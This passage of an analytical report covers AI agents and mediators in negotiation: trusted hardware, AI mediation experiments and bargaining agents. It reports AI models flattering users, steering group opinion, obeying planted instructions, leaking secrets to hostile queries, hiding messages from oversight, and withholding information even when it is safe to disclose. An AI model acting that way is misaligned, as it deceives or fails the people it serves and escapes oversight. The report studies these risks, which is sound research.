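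*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models what this hardware could do for an inventor and an investor. The invention is worth ω to the investor. The inventor could earn α₀ω from it without the investor, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. Without protection, the investor could copy whatever the inventor revealed, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, while the investor gets nothing.

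With protection, each side sends an AI agent into the trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention, and the investor's agent examines it and makes an offer. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment. If either refuses, the program deletes everything. The agents divide the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution, which gives a price of

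P = ω(1 + α₀)/2.

For example, suppose the invention is worth $50 million and the inventor could earn a fifth of that, $10 million, alone. The price is $50 million × 1.2/2 = $30 million, so the inventor and the investor each gain $20 million compared with having no deal.

The theorems on bargaining with hidden information do not rule this out, because the investor's agent can inspect the invention itself. An agent negotiating a pause could not check how long a company would really tolerate it.

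Stephenson and colleagues prefer full inspection to a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. With such a proof, buyers would have to think of every relevant question. A buyer who wants a forklift might pay for an elephant after receiving proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds. A proof can also help a rival just by revealing that something is possible, as news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have done during the Second World War.

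Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so the model limits how valuable a secret it should protect. The parties split the secret among several hardware suppliers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. The colluders would share ω equally if they got away with it, and each would pay a penalty C if caught. If the chance of catching them is pₖ, collusion does not pay as long as

(1 − pₖ)ω/k ≤ pₖC, or equivalently ω ≤ kCpₖ/(1 − pₖ).

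In a worked estimate, there are five suppliers, and any three together could recover the secret. A single break-in has a 0.5% chance of detection. The chance rises to 4.4% for three suppliers because large conspiracies are easier to spot. The penalty for each supplier is $7.5 billion, roughly the future profits it would lose if customers stopped trusting it. The limit is therefore 3 × 7.5 × 0.0441/0.9559, or about $1 billion. It would fall to about $340 million if conspiracies were no easier to spot than separate break-ins, and to about $38 million with a single supplier. These figures depend heavily on the detection rate, which is assumed rather than measured.

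The agents may also make mistakes. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, α₀ is still one fifth, and the investor's agent misses the right price by a random amount. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, so the investor's main risk is overpaying. Without a spending limit, the investor stops gaining on average once the errors range up to $40 million in either direction. With a limit of $60 million, the right price for the most valuable invention, that threshold rises to $60 million.

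The cap limits losses, but half of all deals still fail however small the errors are, because the inventor's agent rejects every offer below the right price. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but an opponent who learned to manipulate the agent would cause errors that were always in the same direction.

### The same design between AI developers or states

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two AI firms, have promised to keep every training run below 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. They write a program together, choose a language model for it and agree on the few answers the program may give. Each firm checks the attestation, then encrypts its chip logs, electricity records and training code so that only the program can read them. Ordinary code adds up the operations, while the model reads the less orderly documents and looks for runs missing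 from the logs. Each firm then learns only whether the other was within the limit, was over it, or supplied too little evidence to tell. The program deletes everything else. Two governments could do the same with records from their data centres.

In the NDAI model, the invention and the payment are both digital, so the program can release them together. The program cannot deliver Alder's six months of restraint this way, because Alder would have to keep that promise over time. The firms would have to repeat the check throughout the agreement and decide in advance what happens after a breach.

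A language model could also help the firms reach the agreement. Standard cryptographic methods can compare two numbers in secret, but they cannot easily determine whether Alder's exception for "safety research" is compatible with Birch's. Shumailov and colleagues suggested running language models inside trusted execution environments for such tasks, but did not specify how to build the system. Duddu and He consider this proposal the closest to their own. A language model mediating between the firms would report either an acceptable deal or that it had found none. If several firms took part, a failure would not reveal which of them had refused.

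However, the mediator's answer can reveal a secret even if the hardware leaks nothing. Alder would accept a pause of at least two months and Birch one of at most eight. If the mediator announces the midpoint, five months, Alder can calculate that Birch's limit is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 months. Answering only "deal" or "no deal" reveals less, but if Alder could keep asking with different limits, five answers would be enough to find Birch's limit among the whole numbers from 1 to 32. The program therefore has to restrict how often each party can ask.

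The parties can check some parts of the system better than others.

| Part | What a party can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | That the manufacturer's key signed the attestation | That the key is safe and the chip has no exploitable flaw |
| Code | Every line, and that this version ran | That its reviewers did not miss an error |
| Model | That the agreed model ran, and how it performed in tests | That it behaves equally well with new or hostile inputs |
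| Records | That nobody changed them after submission | That they were true and complete when submitted |

The last row matters most for verification. A firm that leaves an entire data centre out of its records can pass a perfectly secure check, so inspectors or independent chip counts would still be needed.

### What researchers have built

Duddu and He built a prototype on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, using three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prototype answers questions about one party's secret document, finds categories common to several parties' secret lists, and searches a private database. The texts came from public datasets in which software had marked names and other details as secret.

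The models revealed secrets in response to 49% to 100% of hostile queries when the hardware was their only protection. The hardware worked as intended, but the models put the secrets in their answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked. Leaks fell to between 0% and 4%. The check added about nine seconds to an answer that otherwise took two or three, and rewriting added another 29 seconds. The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases, though one model became noticeably worse at finding shared categories.

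A 4% leak rate is still high for a state secret. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of extracting something within 17 attempts. The true rate could also be higher. The model that judged whether an answer leaked a secret indirectly was of the same type as the model that had checked the answers, so both may have missed the same leaks. A simple search for the secret words gave similar results, but it could not detect paraphrases.

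The British research agency ARIA is funding work on a larger scale, with a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). The planned tools would turn a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol to carry it out, and report back in a form the user can check. The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), gives "verifiable forgetting" as one example. A lender, for instance, would provably delete an applicant's financial history after making its decision.

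ARIA plans to test these tools against attackers. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, agents will run small businesses at a physical site in Britain, making payments, operating machines and selling real products, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The site is due to open in early 2027. These tests should provide better evidence than laboratory prototypes do, although a leak would harm a shop or factory less than it would harm a government.

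### Whether agents can tell that they are in a safe place

The NDAI model assumes that an agent will reveal everything once it is safe to do so. But a language model runs the same way on any computer, and its only information about its surroundings is the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), an ARIA-funded study, tested how ten language models respond to that text.

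Each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of an invention. The researchers told the model it was either outside a trusted execution environment, where messages might leak, or inside one. In two further versions, they told it that it was inside one and required it to call a verification tool, which reported either a valid or a failed attestation. They used ten inventions and repeated each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another language model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

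| Model | Told it is unprotected | Told it is protected | Protected, and the check passes | Protected, but the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven models disclosed more than they had when the environment was only claimed to be secure, and three disclosed less. GPT-4o disclosed far less after a successful check. An ideal agent would disclose almost everything after a successful check and almost nothing otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close to this but still withheld a good deal when it was safe to disclose, while GPT-5.2 revealed nearly half of the secret after a failed check.

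The test did not use a real trusted execution environment, and the attestation was just a message from the tool. Anyone who controlled the agent's inputs could fake such a message, so a cautious agent might reasonably doubt it, and low disclosure does not always indicate poor judgement. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier.

In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. They expected confidential negotiation to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer, weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages.

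Designers could avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, judge whether the agent is secure. The software can reliably verify an attestation and give the agent the secret only if the check succeeds. The agent would still have to follow an instruction to speak openly, and the Diplomacy trial suggests that current models may not do this readily.

### Flawed or partisan hardware

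An attacker can sometimes infer a secret from the time a chip takes, the power it uses or the order in which it reads its memory. Someone with physical access to the machine can do more. Duddu and He hide some of this information, for example by making every answer take the same time, but they assume that no one attacks the hardware. *zk-Agreements* (2025), a design for confidential contracts, also assumes no physical tampering. This assumption is reasonable for a dispute between two small businesses, but much weaker if an intelligence agency wants the secret and the machine is in its country.

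Stephenson and colleagues accept that hardware can fail and recommend additional protection against physical access. ARIA suggests using secure hardware for lower-stakes dealings and slower cryptographic methods for higher-stakes ones. Parties can also reduce the risk by sharing less. To check the size of a training run, for instance, the program needs records of chip use but not the finished model.

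The makers of the most advanced hardware may also have a stake in the talks. Nvidia, whose chip Duddu and He used, signed the White House accord on AI. A Chinese ministry would have to trust Intel and Nvidia with secrets that the American government would like to see. The penalty in the NDAI model would hardly deter a supplier acting on its own government's orders, since that government could protect it.

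The natural response is to split the secret between suppliers in different countries. If two were American, two Chinese and one from a third country, and recovering the secret took any three, neither side could recover it alone. But a language model has to read the records as a whole. If one supplier's chip reassembles them, that supplier can betray everyone. If the suppliers compute jointly on the separate pieces, they need the cryptographic methods that take about five minutes per token, so a 1,000-token report would take about three and a half days even with a small model. Splitting the work is much more practical for simple arithmetic on training records.

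### Biased or manipulated models

An attestation can prove which model ran, but not that the model is fair. If Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude to mediate between them, OpenAI would have good reason to worry about favouritism. An open model that both companies could test would be a better choice, or they could require several models from different developers to agree. Neither approach would reliably remove a bias that models share because they learned from similar data.

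A party can also try to manipulate a fair model by hiding instructions in the material it submits. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested this on agents that negotiate for a user. Depending on the model, agents obeyed instructions planted in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of cases, and revealed a private fact or their user's limit in response to a pretext in 2% to 56% of cases. An intermediary would be a more attractive target because it holds both sides' secrets.

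Restricting the answers a program can give helps limit the damage from hidden instructions. A program that can return only "within the limit", "over the limit" or "not enough evidence" cannot reveal a training recipe, even if the model follows a hidden instruction to do so. But a hidden instruction could still change "over the limit" to "within the limit", so it is safer to leave as much of the decision as possible to ordinary code and have people review any conclusion that rests mainly on the model's judgement.

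### Cartels and seizures of power

Conspirators face the disclosure problem too, which helps protect everyone else. Companies that want to fix prices have to propose it to competitors who might report them, then check that nobody is secretly undercutting the agreed price. A confidential intermediary could find out whether all of them were willing, compare their sales records and delete the evidence. It would be the same technology that lets AI companies verify a pause in training runs.

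A group planning to seize power could benefit in a similar way. An officer who approaches a colleague about a coup risks arrest if the colleague is loyal. With an intermediary that revealed the plotters' names only once enough of them had joined, nobody would have to approach a colleague first. The same tool could help employees report a dangerous project together when none of them dares to alone, so banning it would also do harm. AI agents may not need special hardware to conspire. ARIA's thesis lists hiding messages from oversight among the new abilities agents bring to their dealings.

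Conspirators who used a confidential intermediary could still betray one another. An informer could pretend to join the coup and receive the names along with everyone else, and a cartel member could tell the authorities that the cartel existed. Regulators could also require companies to use only approved programs for talks with competitors. In Duddu and He's design, an outside body such as a regulator can verify which program and model ran without seeing the private data. The requirement would work for companies that negotiate openly, as they would over a pause. To catch companies that negotiate secretly, cloud providers would have to inspect what their customers run, which would end the confidentiality that honest parties need.

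## Experiments with AI mediators between people

Researchers have so far tested confidential intermediaries mainly on documents and on other AI systems. They have tested AI mediators on thousands of people, but most were volunteers who disagreed about a public question, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, and had no secrets to protect. A good argument may change someone's mind about a question like that. When interests conflict, as when a customer wants a refund from a shopkeeper, the mediator has to find a trade, because argument won't make the shopkeeper want to pay.

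### The Habermas Machine

Much of the later work refers to the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several group statements (for example, 32) that combine the opinions in different ways. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much they would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for every member. The system combines these rankings like votes and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank these themselves and write critiques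 of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the members also rank. They then choose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The system counts the predicted votes by the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when every draft loses to some other draft. Suppose three people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of five, while C's direct win over A has a strength of four, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of five, while B's only chain to A, through C, has a strength of four,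 so A also ranks above B and wins.

An earlier version of the system predicted people's ratings of each statement and could choose between statements by the total rating or by the lowest one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that both approaches assume one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's, which lets people gain by exaggerating. Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, although Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that people will still sometimes be able to gain by misreporting. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated vote, which consists of the predicted rankings and the counting rule, did more than the drafting model to produce statements that groups endorsed.

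The team recruited 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. For comparison, human mediators wrote group statements from the same sort of material as the AI. Participants preferred the AI's statements and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Statements that the AI had revised in response to critiques won more approval than the originals, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants put in.

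Many participants changed their views, and their groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no such reduction in division when people only read one another's opinions, which suggests that the mediated statements had an effect that exposure to other views did not. When the team repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. This result is less reassuring, because it could mean either that one side had better arguments or that the system leaned toward the same side each time.

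If one person in five opposes a proposal, a proportional statement would give that person's opinion a fifth of the weight. The first statements came close to this standard, but the revised ones gave minorities more weight. This may simply be because dissenters had more to criticise in the first draft. The extra weight is useful in a text that every party must sign, but misleading in a summary of public opinion.

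### Criticism of the machine

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. They argue that this trust could rest on a misunderstanding of the designers' choices, such as how to count rankings and train the models, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. These choices can change the outcome. In the earlier example of six people discussing AI policy, choosing the statement with the highest total rating would give "publish all safety tests", while protecting the least satisfied person would give "make companies pay for harm". Researchers could test the objection by explaining the counting rule and its alternatives to a random half of the participants. If that half rated the statements as more biased than the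 other half did, some of the machine's advantage would have come from its reputation for objectivity.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the idea of democracy built into the design. The system treats agreement as the goal, although a good discussion may instead clarify a disagreement. Participants type privately to a machine, and their role shrinks to producing opinions and rating texts. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the statistics are sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. This objection matters in practice for states, because negotiators who have argued with each other for weeks may know whom to call when something later goes wrong, and a machine that passed texts between them would not build those relationships.

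In an essay first published in August 2025, Tessler and colleagues are fairly modest about what the machine achieved. They see the main opportunity as making deliberation quick, fair and possible with many people, rather than surpassing human mediators. The essay starts from a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which including everyone, treating them equally and having them deliberate seriously tend to conflict. A referendum achieves inclusion and equality without much deliberation, while a citizens' assembly achieves equality and deliberation but includes few people. Deliberation can also be slow. Public consultations in the United States on how to allocate donated kidneys led to a widely praised new system, but the process took 20 years.

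The essay also concedes that a system nobody can fully inspect may lack legitimacy, and it recommends building explicit principles of fairness into the design and continuously checking that the system follows them. The vote count is easier to inspect than the model that predicts the votes. That model could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and even a fair count would then use the wrong votes. A delegation working in its third language could be at the same disadvantage in international talks. As for Palomo Hernández's complaint about private participation, Tessler and colleagues leave live conversation to human moderators or other software.

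### AI facilitators in live discussions

A facilitator in a live conversation has to decide when to speak as well as what to write. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help groups of three people divide money among charities. In each of three rounds, participants individually proposed splits between three charities, discussed them by text for five minutes and then proposed splits again. The researchers gave $7,200 to the charities, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where it went.

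One study, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared three models as facilitators. The other, with 675 people in 225 groups, compared no facilitator with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mostly summarised, and the other asked questions and looked for problems such as premature agreement. Neither version improved consensus significantly. There was little room for improvement, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first-round discussion. The payment rule also gave everyone a reason to agree, which is often missing from real disputes. The study had no human facilitators, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better.

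Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages remained about as unevenly divided among members as before. Participants together sent 15 messages per discussion without a facilitator and 14 with one. In the comparison of models, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three humans together wrote 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as Gemini and was the least popular of the three models.

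The facilitators also changed where the money went. Allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. But nine charities and two facilitators give only 18 comparisons, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce p-values below 0.1% among so few. The transcripts suggest the shift happened because the facilitator repeated unusual proposed splits in tidy summaries, and the group then treated them as serious starting points. A mediator that summarises in good faith could have the same effect on a treaty text, and a survey of the delegates' satisfaction would not detect it.

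AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three to one of three conditions. For seven minutes, some people talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, what they actually knew and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed, without any AI, one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid health insurance, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

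Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after reflecting alone, on an index of how well people justified their views, respected other positions and looked for agreement. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gain was concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, which scored 0.38 standard deviations higher with the chatbot than with the video. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions scored about the same. Reflecting alone did not improve the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

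These scores come from Gemma 4, which had also acted as the chatbot. If the chatbot taught people to argue in a style that Gemma scores highly, the scores would exaggerate the benefit. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, compared Gemma's scores with those of a larger Gemini model, and found good agreement. This makes a serious error less likely, though Google developed both models.

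The chatbot did not change how much people's opinions shifted overall. The shift from start to finish was 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after reflecting alone and 0.79 after the video. With the chatbot, more of the shift came before the discussion. The gap between the most extreme members then narrowed by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other conditions. Each of these changes differs significantly from zero, but that does not show that they differ from one another. An AI that prepares people separately has fewer chances to influence the joint text than one that writes the summaries.

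### AI participants

AI systems may also join a discussion as ordinary members. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 play a game in which random pairs independently described the same abstract shape. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for their similarity. Over 40 rounds, the group could develop a common way of describing the shape. The researchers replaced some of the humans with AI agents running on Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, and did not tell players which partners were AI.

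| AI agents | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | AI agents, but not significantly |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | Humans |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | Humans |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | Humans |

A few agents helped the humans agree, because the agents adapted to them. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully and the group agreed less. With 18, agreement recovered, but the group mostly adopted the agents' way of describing things. The group with three agents described a shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed its triangles and squares. A score for how much the descriptions drew on real-world likenesses fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

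The agents had this influence without planning to. They had all learned from the same data, so their first descriptions were already alike, and they changed them less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller, less consistent version of the model, a group with eight agents reached a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53. In a questionnaire afterwards, people were generally less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, although people there agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three.

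Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group for each mixture. Their statistical tests compare individuals, but people in the same group influence one another, so a phrase that happened to catch on early could have swayed a whole group. The exact proportions at which agreement rises and falls are therefore uncertain. The mechanism is more plausible than these thresholds, and it could matter at a conference where many delegations draft their proposals with the same language model. Their drafts would start out similar for reasons unrelated to their governments' interests, and the remaining delegations might mistake that similarity for an emerging consensus.

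### How a mediator's bias can spread

A slight bias matters more if it enters a conversation repeatedly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions the posts expressed. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

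Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when such a system edits what people read from one another. An opinion is a number x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The AI changes it to

y = mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m is the weight it leaves on the original opinion. In each round, people form a new opinion by giving a weight of λ to the view they started with and 1 − λ to the edited opinions of the people around them. A high λ means that people are stubborn.

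Suppose people discuss a pause in AI training, their average support starts at 0.5, and λ, the weight they keep on their initial opinions, is 0.2. The AI has a neutral point of 0.75 and leaves a weight of 0.8 on the opinion it edits, so it turns 0.5 into 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. After one round, average support is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. The AI then edits this higher figure upwards, so support rises to about 0.57 in the next round and eventually settles at 0.61. The AI's first edit added only 0.05, but the final shift is 0.11.

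If everyone is equally stubborn and influence within the network is balanced, the final shift is the initial one multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8/0.36, or about 2.2. A gentler editor has a larger multiplier. With m at 0.95, the AI adds only 0.0125 at first, which would be hard to notice in any single message, but the final shift is 3.3 times that amount. If people are stubborn enough, the final shift is smaller than the initial one. With λ at 0.5 and m at 0.8, for example, the multiplier is about 0.83.

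One set of simulations used the connections between about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of the users had Gemma 3 edit their posts on abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The editing biases were measured, but the opinion changes were only simulated, and Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether real people shift this way. Writers in the simulations also never correct an edit that misrepresents them. Participants using the Habermas Machine, however, could criticise a statement, and a delegation would certainly object if a mediator strengthened the other side's demand. A small change in emphasis is more dangerous because it can pass unnoticed through many drafts.

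The operator can also bias an AI mediator with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. In each of five runs, Grok supplied three pieces of context per post. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of this context supported the author's position. For posts against, more than half did. The published instructions included a request to challenge "mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed this request, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Parties who appoint an AI mediator therefore need to see its full instructions and know which model it uses. Remote attestation could prove that nobody had changed the instructions or the model.

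### Disputes over money and reputation

The evidence is much more limited for conflicts of interest. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a dispute over an online purchase. A buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew believes the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews, and apologies. All 164 sellers in the analysis were human. GPT-4o always played the buyer, which the sellers learned only afterwards.

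The sellers had either no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator. The human mediators were untrained people recruited online. The AI mediator used a small version of GPT-5 to decide after each message whether to step in, and the full version to write its own messages. Sellers received a $3.50 fee and a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well the deal matched their priorities. They received no bonus if either side walked away.

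With the AI mediator, 26 of 55 disputes (47%) ended without a deal, compared with 32 of 59 (54%) with no mediator and 29 of 50 (58%) with a human one. These differences are not statistically significant. The samples are so small that, compared with no mediator, the AI might have done anything from lowering the failure rate by about 25 percentage points to raising it by about 11.

The AI mediator did calm the sellers. A language model scored the negative emotion in their messages from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.24 before the interventions to 0.18 after them. Human mediators had no significant effect. In disputes without a mediator, negative emotion did not fall significantly after the points where the AI would have stepped in, so the change was probably not just tempers cooling with time. The emotion scores are only moderately reliable. They agreed fairly well with human ratings for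 anger (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all for fear (0.03).

Hale and Gratch also examined whether mediators helped the two sides find better deals. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. The AI buyer always gave 57 to the refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. A seller might give 70 points to removing the buyer's review and 10 to each of the other issues. If that seller pays the full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 70. If neither concedes on these two issues, the buyer gets only 14 points and the seller 10. A seller who, like the buyer, cared most about the refund would have much less to trade.

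When the two sides' priorities differed most, their combined scores tended to be higher with the AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The AI suggested a trade after 38% of the disputants' messages, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one case, a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise, whereas the AI listed two complete packages. This difference in approach could explain the higher scores, although the experiment did not test it separately.

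The mediator's task was easier than it would be in a real dispute, because it could see both sides' points. The sellers had no reason to mislead it, since their bonuses depended on the priorities they had stated. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, by contrast, worthwhile deals fail because a party gains by hiding what it would accept. Another doubt is that the AI buyer, GPT-4o, may respond to proposals from another OpenAI model differently from how an angry customer would. Hale and Gratch mention an earlier study of disputes between people, in which human mediators got better results when their choices matched what a language model later recommended. But the mediators whose choices matched may have been more skilled in other ways too.

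### Preparing people before they negotiate

Human mediators often speak to each party alone before a joint meeting to learn what matters to them and help them prepare. Many skip this step to save time or money. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey in which 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases held no substantive discussions before the first session. They built a system for this stage from four GPT-4o modules. One infers a party's priorities, another talks to the party, a third checks each reply before it is sent, and the last writes a report for the human mediator.

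Thirty-eight students prepared for an argument with fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to professional human mediators. No negotiation followed, so the study could measure only how prepared the students felt and how well the mediators understood them. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with the humans. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

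The AI also flattered the students, affirming what they had said in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the human mediators. On average, students rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before after talking to the AI (by 0.20 points), and less important after talking to a human (by 0.36 points). With so few students this is only suggestive, but it is the opposite of what preparation should do. A government that prepared this way could enter the talks more attached to its demands.

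Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the roommates disagreed. In a follow-up with 22 more students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%, and the checking module rejected 22% of draft replies, up from 3%. Students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly with the new version but not the old one, while their trust in the mediator rose significantly only with the old one. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions, so the redesign may not have caused the difference in trust. If it did, designers will have to trade some trust in the mediator for better preparation.

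### Delegations with instructions from home

Most participants in these experiments spoke for themselves and could change their minds, but a diplomat usually cannot. Suppose a delegate has instructions to accept a pause in AI training of at most eight months. A good mediator might convince her that ten months would be wiser, but she could not agree without asking her government. The ministers who decide would not have taken part in the discussion that persuaded her, and might suspect she had grown too close to the other side. The convergence of participants' opinions, one of the Habermas Machine's most striking results, is therefore weak evidence that governments would converge.

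The stakes in these experiments were also too low to show how a mediator would cope with manipulation. A seller whose dispute ended without a deal lost a bonus of no more than $3, so volunteers had little reason to manipulate the mediator. A government negotiating over AI could lose a military advantage or a large part of an industry, so it would have good reason to study the mediator beforehand, misstate its own priorities and plant instructions in its documents.

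The findings about drafting are more likely to carry over. A delegation loses little by looking at another proposed text, and it can consult its government before committing. An AI that quickly produces several versions, predicts who will object to each and suggests trades between issues could be useful even if it is often wrong. This applies most early in talks, when proposals are not binding. The evidence is much weaker for letting such a system choose the final text or decide what each side hears about the other.

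Professional negotiators may be harder to steer, because their lawyers read every line. But the facilitators in the charity experiment influenced people by choosing which proposals to repeat, and a lawyer checking the wording of a summary could easily miss what it left out. Small delegations, which often cannot send someone to every meeting, would depend most on such summaries.

Researchers could make these experiments more like diplomacy without recruiting diplomats. They could give each participant written instructions from an absent principal, pay participants according to how well the deal serves the principal's interests, and require the principal to approve the deal after seeing only its text. They could also reward participants for misleading the mediator, and compare the AI with experienced human mediators instead of beginners. If the AI still produced more deals that principals accepted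 than the human mediators did, governments would have a much better reason to try AI mediation.

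## Experiments with AI agents that bargain for someone

An AI delegate can fail its principal by bargaining badly or by pursuing something the principal does not want. Researchers have measured bargaining skill in well over 100,000 simulated negotiations, but they have much less evidence on whether delegates pursue what their principals want. In nearly all of these experiments, the principal is a few lines of instructions rather than a person who could object to the result.

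### The 2025 competition

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated game of cooperation, then played them all against one another. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues used the same format for AI agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to each write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. One scenario was the sale of a chair, in which one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a lease and a job offer, each involved several issues, so the agents could trade concessions.

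The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much the pair created, how many turns they took and how satisfied the other side was. The other side was also an AI agent, so satisfaction here means only a model's answers to a questionnaire, though these answers correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from people who bargained against the agents.

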